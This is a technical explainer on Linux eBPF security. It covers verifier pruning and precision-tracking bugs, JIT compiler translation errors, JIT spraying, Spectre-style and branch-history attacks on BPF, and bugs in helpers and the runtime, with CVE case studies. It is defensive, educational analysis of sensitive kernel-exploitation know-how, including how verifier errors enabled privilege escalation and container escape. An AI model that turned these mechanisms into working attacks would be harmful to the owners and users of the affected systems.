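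Run-time checks on pointer arithmetic limited the damage at first. When the verifier has recorded an exact value for a register, the kernel rewrites the addition to use that value instead of the register's actual contents. The kernel does not do this for numbers passed to helpers, such as the length of a copy, and Liber used that omission to gain root privileges from an ordinary user account.

A deny list permits anything its developers did not think to refuse. Each time they added a pointer-or-null type, they had to remember to add it to this list. Forgetting caused no visible trouble, because legitimate programs check pointers for null before doing arithmetic on them. With a list of permitted types, the verifier would have refused arithmetic on a forgotten type even where it was safe, and a developer with a rejected program would have complained.

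Newer kernels no longer use the list for this purpose. They record "may be null" as a flag that any pointer type can have, and they reject arithmetic on any pointer with that flag, so the rule automatically covers new pointer types.

### Why the verifier skips paths

The verifier simulates both outcomes of every test it cannot decide, so each such test can double the number of paths. A program with 20 independent tests in a row has 2²⁰ paths, and even at one instruction per path the verifier would exceed its limit of a million instructions. Without a shortcut, it would reject many ordinary programs.

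The shortcut is pruning. At certain points in the program, such as places where two paths meet, the verifier saves its state. When it reaches the same point again by another path, it compares the current state with the old one. If the old state led to no violation and covers everything the current state could be, the verifier skips the rest of the current path. In the notation used earlier, it may skip if

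γ(current) ⊆ γ(old)

Suppose the verifier reaches an instruction with a register in [0, 63] and finds the rest of the program safe. If it later reaches the same instruction with that register in [0, 10], it can stop checking that path because it has already covered every case. If the first range had been [0, 10] and the second [0, 63], it would have to continue. According to the kernel documentation on pruning, expanded by Zingerman (2023), all registers must pass this comparison, including those the program has saved on the stack.

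*Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) dates the verifier's core to 26 September 2014 and the first version of pruning to three days later. Developers then made the comparison of states more lenient so that it would succeed more often. Since 2017 the verifier has tracked which registers the rest of the program still reads, so that it can ignore the others. In June 2019 developers also let it ignore differences between numbers when those numbers do not affect safety.

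### Which numbers have to match

In the following program, r0 starts as a pointer to an 8-byte map value:

```
1   r6 = 9
2   if a random number is 0, go to 4
3   r6 = 2
4   r0 = r0 + r6
5   read the byte at r0
```

The verifier first follows the path that doesn't jump. On that path r6 is 2, so the program reads byte 2 of the value, which is allowed. The verifier then returns to the path that jumps and reaches instruction 4 with r6 at 9. It must not skip this path, because byte 9 lies outside the value. But if the program only stored r6 in the map as a statistic, both 2 and 9 would be harmless, and the verifier could safely skip the second path.

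To tell these cases apart, the verifier initially assumes that no number's exact value matters. When the program uses a number in a way that affects safety, such as by adding it to a pointer or passing it to a helper as a length, the verifier marks the register that holds it. It then walks backwards through the instructions and marks everything the number came from. If it reaches r6 = r7 while r6 is marked, it moves the mark to r7. Kernel developers call this precision tracking, and a "precise" register is one whose exact value matters when the verifier compares states.

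The scheme is sound only if the walk finds every source of the number, because the verifier ignores differences in any number it has not marked. Starovoitov merged fixes for two cases in which the walk missed a source. In the first, which Paul Chaignon explained using a program much like the one above, the walk overlooked numbers saved to the stack in units smaller than eight bytes, so they could go unmarked. The second involved operations such as shifting r1 by r5. If r1 was already marked, the walk stopped there and never reached r5.

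### CVE-2023-2163: the register that decided a comparison

For nearly four years, the walk did not properly account for conditional jumps. Daniel Borkmann, who fixed the error, traced it to the original precision-tracking commit of June 2019 and gave an example in which two paths reach the same test, "jump if r6 is at most r9".

| Register | Old state at the test | Current state at the test | Result of the comparison |
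|---|---|---|---|
| r6 | any number, marked | any number up to 2⁶⁴ − 2³¹ | current range fits inside the old one |
| r9 | 0, not marked | 2⁶⁴ − 2³¹ | ignored |

On the path that the verifier checked first, r9 was 0. If the program jumps, r6 must also be 0, because no unsigned number is smaller than 0. If it doesn't jump, the next instruction sets r6 to 0. The program later uses r6 to calculate an offset into a 48-byte map value, and this access is safe because r6 is 0 either way. The verifier marked r6 because the offset came from it, but it did not mark r9, although r6 had to be 0 on the jumping path only because r9 was 0.

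When the verifier arrived by the other path, it ignored the difference in r9 and skipped checking the rest of the path. The program takes this path at run time. Because r6 is 1024, which is below 2⁶⁴ − 2³¹, the program jumps with r6 unchanged and accesses memory 8192 bytes from the start of the value.

After the fix, if either register in a comparison has a mark, the verifier marks both. In Borkmann's example, it then processes 49 instructions instead of 36 and rejects the program. Pruning therefore saves less time than it did before the fix.

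Google's security team found the bug with Buzzer, a tool that generates eBPF programs and runs those the verifier accepts to see whether they misbehave. It was the first bug found with Buzzer, according to Google's *Introducing a new way to buzz for eBPF vulnerabilities* (2023). The team's exploit, published by Lopez Jaimez, Inge and colleagues in *CVE-2023-2163*, uses the bug to read and write arbitrary kernel memory, gain higher privileges and escape from a container.

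In December 2023, developers on the Linux kernel mailing list reduced another pruning error to a small test program. The verifier had skipped a path that the program took when it ran, and after a few runs the test crashed its virtual machine with a division error.

### CVE-2026-43009 and CVE-2026-43030

An atomic fetch instruction changes a number in memory and returns the old value in a register, without letting another processor intervene. When walking backwards, the verifier treated it as an ordinary store, which only reads the register. In Borkmann's example, from the commit that Starovoitov merged, the program puts 8 on the stack, fetches it into r2, and adds r2 to a pointer. The 8 came from the stack, so the verifier should have moved the mark to that stack slot. Instead it kept looking for an earlier write to r2 and stopped at an instruction that had set r2 to 0. The slot remained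 unmarked, so the verifier could treat two paths that left different numbers in it as equal.

This is CVE-2026-43009, reported by the security firm STAR Labs. The fix attributes the bug to the commits that created the atomic instructions. As with the pointer types, developers had added something new, and older code elsewhere in the verifier handled it with a default that was unsafe for it. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-43009* (2026), last updated in September 2026, lists kernels from 5.12 on as affected and fixed releases only in the 6.18 and 6.19 series and from 7.0 on.

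The fault in CVE-2026-43030 was in the comparison of states, not in the marks. A packet pointer's range is normally the number of bytes a program may read. An old state with a smaller range therefore covers a current state with a larger one, because a program that is safe with 10 readable bytes is also safe with 20. But the verifier also uses this field for a special value that means the pointer lies beyond the packet's end. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43030* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's incident response centre, explains that the comparison could succeed when the old state had this special value and the current state had an ordinary range.

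These two states lead to different code. If a pointer is past the packet's end, the verifier can predict the result of a later test against that end, so it doesn't analyse the branch for packets that are long enough. A program in the current state may take that unanalysed branch. The bug affected kernels from 5.11 on, and the 5.10 series from 5.10.155, until fixes in spring 2026.

### Registers that share a bound

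If a program copies r0 to r1 and then checks that r1 is at most 10, r0 is at most 10 too. Compilers produce code that depends on this, so the verifier gives the two registers the same identifier and applies new bounds to both. Once the program changes either register, the verifier has to remove the link.

In CVE-2026-43070, the verifier kept the identifier that marks two registers as equal after a byte swap had changed one of them. A byte swap reverses the order of the bytes in a number, which programs need because network protocols and most processors order them differently. Suppose r0 and r1 share an identifier and both hold 256, and the program swaps the two lowest bytes of r1, which turns it into 1. If the program then tests that r1 is at most 1, the verifier records that r0 is at most 1 too, although it is still 256. The fix by Yazhou Tang and colleagues, which Starovoitov merged, removes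 the identifier from the swapped register. This bug, too, came from a change that made the verifier more precise, in this case by letting it track individual bits through a byte swap.

Links also complicate pruning. The identifiers are arbitrary numbers, so equivalent states can use different ones. The verifier therefore builds a table that maps identifiers in the old state to those in the current state. If r2 has identifier A in the old state and B in the current one, every register that has A in the old state must have B in the current one.

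Since Linux 6.11 the verifier has also linked registers that differ by a constant, such as r3 = r2 + 10. It entered these links in the table separately, without checking them against the ordinary ones. In the example from Borkmann's fix for CVE-2026-53081, r3 is r2 + 10 in the old state but r4 + 10 in the current state, where r4 is unrelated to r2. The verifier treated the two states as equivalent. If the rest of the program checks that r2 is at most 5 and then uses r3 as an offset, the check limits r3 to at most 15 in the old state but does not limit it in the current one. STAR Labs reported this bug too.

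A separate fix from March 2026 addressed a conflict between these features. The code for comparing states and the code for passing marks backwards both relied on the assumption that a register the program no longer reads could not carry a mark. According to a Linux kernel (2026) commit message, linked registers broke this assumption because a mark can spread along a link to such a register.

### What the verifier assumes about helpers

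The verifier relies on each helper's declaration, which can specify more than the types of the arguments and the return value. If a helper takes a pointer to a buffer, its declaration can include a flag for whether the helper only reads the buffer (MEM_RDONLY) or may write to it (MEM_WRITE).

The verifier must account for whether a helper writes to the memory it is passed, because the verifier tracks what a program has stored on its stack. Suppose a program stores 1 in a stack slot, passes the slot's address to a helper, then loads the value back and uses it as an offset into an object. The value is still 1 if the helper only reads the slot, but if the helper writes 5000 there and the verifier still records 1, it may approve an access far outside the object.

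In CVE-2026-45903, several helpers carried neither flag. According to Red Hat's security database entry, *CVE-2026-45903*, the verifier could then assume that a buffer was unchanged after a call that had changed it. Red Hat lists incorrect optimisations and damaged data as consequences but does not describe an attack. The missing flag had the same effect as the missing list entry in CVE-2022-23222, because in both cases the verifier made the permissive assumption when information was missing. If it had treated a buffer without a flag as possibly overwritten, it would have rejected some safe programs but remained sound on this point.

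### Demonstrated exploits and inferred ones

Researchers have published working exploits for two of these seven bugs, CVE-2022-23222 and CVE-2023-2163. For the five from 2026, the public evidence consists of the fixes, their accompanying descriptions and examples, and severity scores. In October 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-53081, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-53081* (2026).

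The scores are estimates of what an attacker could achieve. Four of the five bugs have a score of 7.8 out of 10 in their CVE records. For CVE-2026-43009, the CVE Program argues "by analogy with similar verifier/runtime divergence bugs" that an attacker could read kernel memory. The analogy is reasonable, given what Google's team achieved with a missing mark in 2023, but nobody has publicly shown such an attack using this bug. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009* gives it a score of 5.5, counting only the risk of a crash.

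Other differences in scores come from assumptions about who can load programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43070* gives a score of 6.4 because only root can use eBPF on the company's systems. The CVE Program scored CVE-2026-53081 at 7.8 on the assumption that an administrator has delegated the right to load programs to users inside a container.

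## Errors below the verifier: the JIT compiler and speculative execution

The verifier analyses bytecode, but the processor normally runs the machine code that the JIT compiler makes from it. If the translation changes what a program does, the verifier's approval no longer guarantees that the program is safe. Even when the translation is exact, what the processor does can differ from what the verifier analysed, because modern processors run some instructions ahead of time on a guess and undo them if the guess was wrong.

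### A return value cut in half

BPF's designers kept its instructions close to those of real processors, which Gbadamosi and colleagues say makes JIT compilers simpler to write. Function calls are harder to translate because each processor architecture has its own convention for returning a result.

CVE-2025-22048 was such an error on LoongArch, the architecture of the Chinese chip maker Loongson. The LoongArch JIT compiler keeps BPF's result register, r0, in machine register a5, but ordinary LoongArch functions return results in a0. The compiler must therefore add an instruction that copies a0 to a5 after a call to a kernel function.

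An eBPF program can also call its own functions, called subprograms. These already leave their results in a5, but the compiler added the copy after these calls too. According to Chen, in *LoongArch*, an earlier commit had made BPF code also place a sign-extended version of its result in a0 when it exits. Sign extension uses only the lower 32 bits, so it preserves a small number but corrupts a 64-bit address.

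The table uses an invented address to show what happened.

| Step | Bytecode | Machine code |
|---|---|---|
| Subprogram sets its result | r0 = 0x9000000102345678 | a5 = 0x9000000102345678 |
| Subprogram exits | r0 unchanged | a0 = 0x02345678 |
| Caller resumes | r0 unchanged | a5 = a0 = 0x02345678 |
| Caller reads a byte at r0 | reads the intended byte | reads at the wrong address |

The verifier was right to approve the read, because nothing in the bytecode alters r0 between the subprogram and its caller. Chen's fix makes the compiler add the copy only after calls to kernel functions.

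One of the kernel's own verifier tests exposed the error by crashing the kernel. OSV's *CVE-2025-22048* (2025) rates the severity 7.8 out of 10 on the assumption that an attacker could read and change data, although Chen describes only the crash. The faulty commit also reached the stable kernels, where it remained in the 6.6 series from 6.6.64 to 6.6.86 and in the 6.1 series for 71 releases, from 6.1.120 to 6.1.190.

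### Jump distances on x86

CVE-2021-29154 affected x86, the architecture of most PCs and servers, and its demonstrated impact was more severe. Krysiuk (2021), in *Linux kernel incorrect computation of branch displacements in BPF JIT compiler*, reported that ordinary users could exploit it to run their own code in the kernel, and developed working demonstrations for 64-bit and 32-bit machines.

x86 instructions vary in length. A conditional jump takes two bytes if its target is within about 128 bytes and six bytes if it is further away. The compiler cannot choose the length until it knows the distance, but the distance depends on the lengths of the instructions in between. It therefore translates the program several times, starting from a generous estimate and shortening jumps as the code shrinks. It stops when the total size no longer changes.

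This works if distances only shrink from one pass to the next. Krysiuk explains in *bpf, x86* why they could grow. For a backward jump, the compiler had already updated the target's position but not the jump's, so it subtracted positions from two different passes.

Suppose that in one pass the target is at byte 200 and the jump is at byte 326, a distance of 126, so the short form is enough. In the next pass, the code before the target shrinks by four bytes and the target moves to byte 196. The compiler still uses the jump's old position, byte 326, so it calculates a distance of 130 and switches to the long form, although the true distance is still about 126. The jump grows by four bytes, cancelling the four bytes saved before the target. If nothing else changes, the total size stays the same and the compiler stops too early. Some jumps in its output then miss their targets by a few bytes.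 A jump that lands in the middle of an x86 instruction makes the processor interpret the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which the verifier never checked.

Krysiuk's patches kept the calculation and added a check. When the compiler writes the final code, it now rejects the program if positions are still moving. The check can reject a safe program, but it stops every program with unsettled jump distances. NVD's *CVE-2021-29154 Detail* lists kernels up to 5.11.12 as affected.

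### A translator for every architecture

Each architecture has its own JIT compiler, so neither the LoongArch error nor the x86 error could harm a machine of the other architecture. x86 has two compilers, for 64-bit and 32-bit processors. A machine's trusted computing base includes only the JIT compiler it uses, but the kernel's developers have to keep all of them correct.

They also cannot test all of them equally well. In 2025 the researcher Luis Gerhorst changed how the verifier and the JIT compilers guard against speculative execution. He wrote that LoongArch probably did not need these protections, but he left them on because he could not test on LoongArch.

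*eBPF Security in the Wild* collected fewer vulnerabilities caused by errors in JIT compilers than by errors in the kernel services that programs use while running. But researchers looking for errors in the verifier's reasoning would not find a faulty translation by the JIT compiler, because the bytecode and the verifier's verdict on it are both correct.

### Program constants as hidden instructions

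A JIT compiler can help an attacker even if it translates correctly. In 2012, before eBPF existed, Keegan McAllister showed this with the classic BPF filters that any Linux user could attach to a network socket.

If a program adds the number K to a register, the compiler usually writes K unchanged into the machine code, so the user who wrote the program chooses some of the bytes in the kernel's executable memory. Those bytes are harmless when the code runs from the beginning, but if the processor starts in the middle of an instruction, it treats them as code. Loading many such programs to fill memory with chosen bytes is called JIT spraying.

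To take control of the kernel with JIT spraying, an attacker also needs a separate bug that diverts the kernel to the hidden code. Processors had by then gained a feature that stops the kernel from running code in user memory, but JIT spraying gets around it by putting the attacker's code in kernel memory. A filter checker cannot prevent this by looking for forbidden operations, because the filter contains none.

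The defence is called constant blinding. For each constant K, the compiler picks a random number R and writes out K xor R in place of K. In plain notation, an addition becomes:

```
original:   r1 = r1 + K

blinded:    t  = (K xor R)      (the compiler works this out in advance)
            t  = t xor R        (t is now K)
            r1 = r1 + t
```

Constant blinding replaces each constant K that the user supplies with K xor R, where R is a random number. The compiled program applies xor with R again to recover K, so its result doesn't change. The machine code contains only R and K xor R, and the user can predict neither. Linux added blinding for eBPF in 2016. It makes programs longer and slower, so it is off by default, but an administrator can turn it on for unprivileged users or for everyone.

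### Why a bounds check can fail during speculation

A processor may wait hundreds of cycles for a value from memory. If a program's next step depends on that value, the processor predicts which way the program will go and continues on that path, which is called speculative execution. When the value arrives, the processor keeps the results if the prediction was right and discards them otherwise.

The earlier example program exits if r1 is greater than 63 and otherwise reads byte r1 of a 64-byte map value. If r1 is 200 but the processor predicts that the program will not exit, the processor may read byte 200, past the end of the value, before it detects the mistake. It then discards the result, leaving no trace of the read in the registers. By the rules of the instruction set, the program exited without reading anything, which matches the verifier's analysis.

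The discarded read can still leave traces in the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. If code that runs during the misprediction uses the secret byte to choose another address to read, the data at that address is loaded into the cache. An attacker can later work out the address, and from it the secret byte, by timing reads. These attacks are known as Spectre, after research published in January 2018. They let an attacker read kernel memory but not write to it, which is less than most of the verifier bugs allow. But kernel memory can contain passwords, encryption keys and addresses that make other attacks easier.

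Spectre attacks need suitable code in the kernel, and BPF allowed attackers to supply their own. In the original 2018 work, Jann Horn of Project Zero used BPF as an ordinary user on an Intel server processor to read about 2,000 bytes of kernel memory per second through mispredicted bounds checks. In a second attack, from inside a virtual machine, he made the processor speculatively run the host kernel's BPF interpreter. Kernel developers responded with an option to build Linux without the interpreter, and kernels built that way have to JIT-compile every BPF program.

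The masks that the kernel inserts before pointer additions also help against mispredicted bounds checks, because the program computes each mask from the actual offset, regardless of which branch the processor predicted.

### Analysing paths that the program cannot take

Masks do not help if a misprediction changes what kind of value a register holds. Suppose r6 holds a valid pointer. The program replaces it with an arbitrary number if r0 is 0, and later reads memory at r6 if r0 is 1. Since r0 cannot be both 0 and 1, the read always uses the valid pointer, and the verifier would be right to accept the program. But the processor predicts the two tests separately. If it mispredicts one, it can run both the replacement and the read, and use the arbitrary number as an address.

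In 2021, developers extended the verifier to cover this case. When it can show that a test has only one possible outcome, it now also analyses the path for the other outcome, which the processor might take by mistake. In the example, it follows the path on which both blocks run and finds a read through a value that is not a pointer. Until 2025, it rejected the whole program in such cases. Like the masks, these checks apply only to programs whose loader lacks CAP_PERFMON.

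Gerhorst and colleagues tested 364 compiled BPF files from open-source projects, including Cilium and the kernel's own examples and tests, and found that the defence affected between 31% and 54% of programs. The kernel's tests are not typical of programs in use, and many real programs run with enough privileges to avoid these checks. Still, the result suggests how much ordinary code looks dangerous once the verifier has to consider impossible paths. Users who needed the affected programs could turn the protections off, but this exposed the rest of the system.

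Gerhorst's alternative, which Starovoitov merged in June 2025, keeps the analysis but changes how the verifier handles a problem that exists only on a mispredicted path. The verifier now places a speculation barrier before the unsafe instruction. The barrier is an instruction that stops later ones from running until the processor has checked whether its earlier predictions were right. This prevents the unsafe read on the mispredicted path and only delays the program when the prediction was correct.

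Because of this waiting, tracing and profiling programs took 0% to 62% longer than they did without protections. Loxilb, a network load balancer, handled traffic 14% more slowly over SCTP, a protocol used mainly in telephone networks, but showed no significant slowdown over the far more common TCP. The new barriers slow only programs that the kernel previously rejected. Some very complex programs are still rejected, as are some that access the stack at a variable position. Gerhorst notes that the kernel may accept such a program on one processor and reject it on another that is vulnerable to Spectre.

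The verifier can also omit a barrier that is needed. In Spectre v4, a processor speculatively reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has taken effect, and so gets the old contents. The verifier therefore puts barriers after some writes to the stack. In June 2026 Nuoqi Gui sent Starovoitov a fix for a case in which it left one out. The bug occurred when a program wrote to the upper half of an eight-byte stack slot whose lower half held zeros. The verifier numbered the slot's bytes in one order when it recorded a write and in another when it checked whether the write needed a barrier. It therefore examined the zeroed half instead of the half being written, and added no barrier.

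Gui traced the error to an earlier commit that had strengthened the same protection. He did not claim that the error was exploitable. Linux kernel mailing list records show that Starovoitov applied the fix within days.

### Branch history and classic filters

Spectre v2 exploits indirect branches, which are jumps that take their destination from a register or from memory. The processor predicts the destination from earlier behaviour, and an attacker who causes a misprediction can make the kernel speculatively run code that leaks data.

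Processor makers responded by keeping predictions learned in user mode separate from those used in the kernel. But a prediction can also depend on branch history, a record of the jumps the processor has recently taken. Intel's separation covered the predicted destinations but not this history (Gupta, 2024, *x86/bhi*). A user could therefore still influence which of the kernel's own stored predictions the processor chose. This attack is called Branch History Injection.

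Unprivileged eBPF made such attacks easier because the attacker could load the leaking code. In October 2021, Pawan Gupta of Intel sent Starovoitov a patch that turned unprivileged eBPF off by default, as several Linux distributions had already done. But in 2024, the VUSec research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed in its Native BHI work that an attacker could do without eBPF by using code already in the kernel. Linux now clears the branch history on entry to the kernel through a system call, or uses a hardware control for the same purpose on newer Intel processors.

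Clearing the branch history on kernel entry helps only if users cannot shape it afterwards. *Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, 2025) showed that they can do so with classic BPF filters. Unprivileged users can still load these filters through seccomp, which lets a program restrict its own system calls. The filters can only jump forwards, but they run in kernel mode, and their jumps enter the branch history. The attack needs no forbidden operation, so a checker that enforced the language's rules perfectly would still accept the filter.

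According to VUSec's *Training Solo* page, an exploit of this kind read kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes per second on Intel processors, including the latest generation. A second exploit reached 17 kilobytes per second on somewhat older models by using a hardware flaw, now called Indirect Target Selection, in which branches with fixed destinations affect predictions for indirect branches. Some Arm processors were also vulnerable to the history-based attack. The two AMD generations tested did not speculatively run the predicted code for indirect branches in the kernel, at least with AMD's own protection switched on.

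The kernel's fix went into the JIT compilers. Sneddon's *x86/bpf* describes how classic filters bypassed Intel's hardware control by creating branch history in kernel mode. On x86, the compiler now ends a classic filter with a sequence that clears this history before the kernel continues. Sneddon limited the change to filters from unprivileged users and left out eBPF programs, which have their own protections. The compiler also adds a new Intel instruction, the Indirect Branch History Fence, which stops later predictions from using history from before the fence. According to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'ibti-hisory-for-linus-2025-05-06'* (2025), the newest processors need this instruction for full protection, while older ones ignore it. For 64-bit Arm, Morse's *arm64* added a similar sequence to filters that seccomp loads.

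The bytecode contains none of these extra instructions, so a JIT compiler that translated only what the verifier had approved would be insecure on the affected processors. Removing classic filters would not prevent every attack. After the VUSec disclosure, Google researchers described kernel code that might shape branch history without any BPF program, and Wiebing and Giuffrida found signs that attackers could exploit the hardware fault without filters.

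## Bugs in the kernel services that verified programs call

Even with a flawless verifier and JIT compiler, an eBPF program could trigger a bug in the kernel, because both deal only with the program's own instructions. Most useful programs also call helpers. The verifier checks the arguments of these calls but doesn't analyse the helpers' C code, or the kernel code that stores map entries and attaches programs to hooks.

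### How much code a helper call can reach

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, measured how much unverified code the 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 rely on by counting the kernel functions each helper can call, directly or through other functions. The helper that returns the current process's ID calls none. bpf_sys_bpf, which lets a BPF program perform some operations of the bpf() system call, can call 4,845. About a third of the helpers can call at least 500. The true numbers are higher, because the analysis did not follow calls through function pointers. The kernel was also gaining about 50 helpers every two years, and developers had begun to let BPF programs call existing internal functions that were not written for BPF.

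Huang, Sampson and colleagues point out in *SoK* that helpers rely on the verifier's checks, so a program that gets a bad pointer past the verifier can have a helper use it.

A program can also cause damage with arguments that the verifier correctly approves under its own rules. Jia's team wrote a program that passed bpf_sys_bpf a data structure containing a null pointer. The verifier does not inspect pointers inside such a structure, and the kernel crashed when the helper followed this one. The bug, now CVE-2022-2785, also let an attacker read arbitrary kernel memory.

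The team also got around the rule that programs must terminate. The helper bpf_loop runs one of the program's functions a given number of times, so the verifier does not have to simulate every iteration. But a function that bpf_loop is running can itself call bpf_loop, and the repetitions multiply. With a million repetitions at each of three levels, the innermost function runs 10¹⁸ times, which takes about 32 years at one nanosecond each. The researchers let their program run for 800 seconds while it held a lock that delays the freeing of kernel memory, which was more than long enough for the kernel to report a stall. They calculated that deeper nesting, combined with jumps from one BPF program to another, could keep a program running for millions of years.

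### How bugs divide among the parts of eBPF

*eBPF Security in the Wild* examines where eBPF's bugs occur, starting from 11,388 records from 2016 to 2025. The records came from kernel bug-fix commits, the NVD vulnerability database, and syzbot, a Google service that continuously tests Linux with generated inputs. Removing records that did not concern eBPF and merging those that pointed to the same commit left 2,766 bugs. A manual check of 600 of these found that 96.7% belonged in the set.

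The paper attributes 1,851 bugs to the runtime (the helpers, maps and other kernel code that programs use while running), 520 to the verifier, 222 to the JIT compilers and 172 to the official user-space tools. These add up to 2,765, one short of the stated total. Another breakdown in the paper covers only 2,234 bugs, but the proportions are similar, with 70.6% in the runtime and 17.4% in the verifier.

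The researchers then examined the causes of 642 bugs sampled from the more common classes of weakness. They took at least 50 from each class, so the sample slightly over-represents the smaller ones.

| Part of eBPF | Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime (420) | Concurrency and locking | 135 |
| | Faults in other kernel subsystems that BPF exposes | 100 |
| | Lifetimes of kernel objects | 80 |
| | Helpers | 58 |
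| | Maps and storage | 28 |
| | Code that runs BPF programs | 19 |
| Verifier (114) | Number ranges | 30 |
| | Pointer types | 29 |
| | Merging, pruning and patching | 21 |
| | Other implementation errors | 20 |
| | Assumptions about what kernel functions do | 14 |
| JIT compilers (54) | All causes | 54 |
| User-space tools (43) | All causes | 43 |
| Mismatches between parts (11) | All causes | 11 |

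The verifier's bugs are spread fairly evenly across its tasks, so repairing the number arithmetic alone would have prevented about a quarter of them.

The dataset is of little use for judging how dangerous these bugs are. Fixing commits make up 88.2% of it, CVE entries 7.1% and syzbot reports 4.7%. The researchers call all of these vulnerabilities, but nobody has shown that most of them are exploitable. Several commits may also repair the same bug; in a sample of 200 commits, 5% were duplicates. A count also weighs a memory leak the same as a verifier error that lets an ordinary user take control of the machine.

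The verifier leads when only security bugs are counted. Jia's team searched the commit logs of 2021 and 2022 for security-related fixes, confirmed each by hand, and found 22 in the verifier and 18 in helpers. Their count left out maps and most of the rest of the runtime, which partly explains the verifier's lead. The kinds of bug also differed. Six of the 18 helper bugs were null-pointer errors, which usually just crash the kernel. The verifier accounted for six of the seven out-of-bounds accesses and all five leaks of kernel addresses, both of which are more useful to an attacker. Huang and colleagues report that the verifier has more CVEs than any other part of eBPF. The runtime can still have the most bugs overall, because CVEs include only the bugs that somebody thought worth registering as vulnerabilities.

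Huang's team also cites 325 memory errors that syzbot had found in eBPF, 169 of them since 2023, as evidence against the verifier, because it had accepted the programs involved. That is fair if the verifier is supposed to keep the kernel safe from everything a program can trigger. But the errors don't show that the verifier misjudged the programs, since an accepted program may have reached a bug in the kernel's map code.

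### CVE-2023-0160: a deadlock between two processors

Concurrency and locking errors were the largest group in the sample. Kernel code uses locks to stop two processors from changing the same data at once. A processor that needs a lock held by another waits until the lock is released. If two processors each hold a lock that the other needs, both wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

CVE-2023-0160 was a deadlock in sockhash, a type of map that stores network sockets. Sockhash divides its entries into buckets, each with its own lock, and the function that deletes an entry takes the bucket's lock first. Because an interrupt can make the processor run other code partway through this function, the function blocked soft interrupts, which are work the kernel postpones briefly after a device signals it. It did not block hardware interrupts, the signals themselves.

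| Processor 0 | Processor 1 |
|---|---|
| Takes the bucket's lock to delete an entry | Takes the scheduler's lock |
| A hardware interrupt arrives | Tries to take the bucket's lock and waits |
| The interrupt code tries to take the scheduler's lock and waits | Still waiting |

Ordinary kernel code has no reason to delete a socket from a map while the scheduler is choosing the next process to run. But BPF programs can run at many points in the kernel, including inside interrupt handlers, and can change maps from there. The locking code was written when fewer kinds of code could call the delete function. The fix makes that function also block hardware interrupts while it holds the lock.

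The verifier could not have caught this, because it doesn't model the order in which different processors take the kernel's locks. The kernel's own lock checker reported the problem on Linux 5.15.25 and 5.19.

### CVE-2024-26611: a packet with no ordinary memory page

In another 100 cases, BPF exposed a fault elsewhere in the kernel. XDP networking programs run as soon as a packet arrives, and they can call a helper to shorten the packet. A large packet may occupy several buffers, and if the program cuts off everything in the last one, the kernel has to release that buffer.

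The release code treated every buffer as if it came from the kernel's ordinary page allocator. Linux 6.4 let programs receive packets of several buffers in zero-copy mode, in which the network hardware writes packets straight into memory shared with an application. These buffers come from a separate pool. When the release code looked up the memory page for such a buffer, it got a null pointer, and using that pointer crashed the kernel. The BPF program had used the helper correctly to shorten a packet, and this was the only way to shrink zero-copy buffers.

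### CVE-2022-50219: a record freed while still in use

Some of the sample's 80 lifetime errors can occur without a helper call or a running program. Linux can attach BPF programs to a control group, a set of processes that it manages together. When somebody detaches a program, the kernel needs memory to rebuild the group's array of active programs.

If the kernel could not allocate that memory, its error-handling code put the record of the attachment back on the group's list, but the calling code then freed the record anyway. The next time the kernel rebuilt the array, it would follow the list's pointer to the freed memory, an error called a use-after-free. This can be dangerous because the kernel may by then have reused that memory, possibly for data an attacker controls.

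### Why code coverage overstated the testing

Syzbot runs a fuzzer called Syzkaller, a tool that generates large numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. A common measure of a fuzzer's progress is code coverage, the share of the code that its inputs have executed. *eBPF Security in the Wild* reports a 72-hour run of Syzkaller on Linux 5.10, using eight virtual machines, and analyzes what the resulting coverage consisted of.

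Syzkaller ran about 140 million test programs. It covered 47% of the verifier's main file and 53% of the main file of the x86-64 JIT compiler, but the testing was less thorough than these figures suggest. It kept only 4,165 inputs as useful for reaching new code, and only 642 of those tried to load a BPF program. The verifier accepted 368. More than 90% of the loading inputs used one of two program types, although the verifier applies different rules to different types. In the verifier's main file, an average of only 2.1 program types reached each covered piece of code. Coverage of the runtime was also shallow. For hash maps, inputs that never loaded a program reached 264 of the 265 covered locations by creating and changing maps from user space.

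Syzkaller found three kinds of crash, all caused by one error in the ring buffer, where one thread used the buffer while another closed it and freed its memory. The dataset has 514 bugs for Linux 5.10, including many in the verifier and JIT compilers, where Syzkaller found none. A three-day run can't be expected to match what many people found over several years, and a longer run might have done better. But however long it runs, a fuzzer that looks for crashes can miss cases where the verifier accepts an unsafe program, because a program can read memory it should not without causing a crash.

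### Should the verifier be replaced?

Jia and colleagues argued in 2023 that the verifier's restrictions create much of the danger in helpers. Developers need programs to do things that the verifier cannot check, so they write helpers in unverified C to do them. The paper calls these helpers "escape hatches". Some do work that needs no access to the kernel, such as converting text to a number, comparing two strings, or repeating a function (bpf_loop). Because helpers are unverified, even a flawless verifier would check only a small part of the code that runs.

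Their alternative is to write kernel extensions in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors in code not marked as unsafe. Extensions would contain no unsafe code. A trusted compiler outside the kernel would check and sign each one, and the kernel would check only the signature when loading it. A timer would stop an extension that ran too long, and trusted code would release any kernel resources the extension held.

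Because Rust programs can express more, the researchers expected that some helpers could be removed. They cite a preliminary estimate of 16 of the 249, or about 6%. The others would get a Rust interface that rejects bad arguments, which would have prevented the bpf_sys_bpf crash. The interface would help much less with CVE-2023-0160 or CVE-2024-26611, where the calls were legal and the faults were in the underlying C code, so a Rust extension that made the same calls would reach the same faults.

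Supporters of in-kernel checking object that the Rust design moves the trust elsewhere. *SafeBPF* (2024) says that the Rust ecosystem has about 1.6 million lines of code and vulnerabilities of its own, and that a kernel without a verifier has to rely on whoever signed the program. In an LWN comment (2025), an editor of the site likewise wrote that Rust's guarantees differ from BPF's in who does the checking, and that ideally the kernel should do it.

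Kernel developers have mostly kept extending the verifier to accept more kinds of program, which lets them write more logic in verified bytecode and less in helpers. In 2023, for instance, they added 595 lines to it to support a new way of writing loops. Huang and colleagues counted more than 22,000 lines in the verifier of Linux 6.11, eleven times as many as in its first version.

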